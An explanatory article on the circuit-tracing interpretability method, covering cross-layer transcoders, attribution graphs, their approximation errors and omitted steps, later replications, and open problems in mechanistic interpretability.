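Some features persist through many layers, which creates a different problem. If seven successive MLPs each strengthen the signal that the next word should be a country, an analyst who studies each layer separately will find a chain of seven features that all represent the same thing.

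*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) offers a way to shorten such chains. The method replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute made of more interpretable features. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single feature can replace all seven in the example. For a given prompt, the method draws an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features affect one another and the output. Anthropic used it to study several simple behaviours in an 18-layer language model.

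This also helps when a model spreads one step over many layers, because a single feature that writes to all of them can show a combined effect that testing the layers separately would miss. Patrawala and colleagues see a similar advantage when one layer corrects the layer before it, because a transcoder that spans both can represent what remains after the correction.

A deeper model needs a larger substitute. The features from each layer need a separate set of output weights for every layer they can write to, so the substitute for an 18-layer model needs 171 sets and one for a 36-layer model needs 666, nearly four times as many.

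### What the graphs leave out

The substitute only approximates the original model. According to *Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' summary of the method, the largest transcoder predicted the same most likely token as the original model on 50 percent of prompts. Errors can accumulate because each layer works with the approximate outputs of the layers below. As a rough illustration, suppose errors at different layers are independent and any one of them is enough to change the prediction. Each layer would then have to be right about 96 percent of the time to give 50 percent agreement over 18 layers. With 36 equally accurate layers, agreement would fall to 25 percent. This is not a forecast, since real errors may cancel or compound, but Shi and colleagues list accumulated replacement error among the documented failures of methods that recover features.

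According to Knowledge Atlas, the original method also keeps attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information a head moves but not why the head attended to that position. This is a large gap, because both induction heads and the heads that steer attention away from "John" work by changing where attention goes. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added this information to the graphs by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features.

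Shortening a chain of features is safe only when they all represent the same thing. Suppose a model finds the capital of the country containing Lyon by first identifying France and then recalling Paris. A cross-layer transcoder could learn a feature that detects "Lyon" and writes "Paris" directly into a later layer. The output would be right, but the graph would omit the step through France. Training can encourage this shortcut because it penalises active features, and the shortcut needs only one.

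Researchers demonstrated this failure in a toy model and also found preliminary evidence of it in real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. An analyst has to intervene on the original model to tell a repeated feature from a step missing from the explanation. For example, they can replace the model's representation of France with one of Italy and check whether the answer becomes Rome.

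Other groups have since adopted the method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* largely followed the original procedure but used a simpler activation function in the transcoders. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software that draws the graphs for popular open models, and described the graphs as a partial view of the steps behind an output. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, published further replications and extensions on the website Neuronpedia, which also hosts interactive graphs.

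More interpretable features do not necessarily explain a model's mechanism better. Mueller and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders, a related tool, were no better than ordinary neurons for locating the variables a model uses. Shi and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed incompleteness and scalability among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability.
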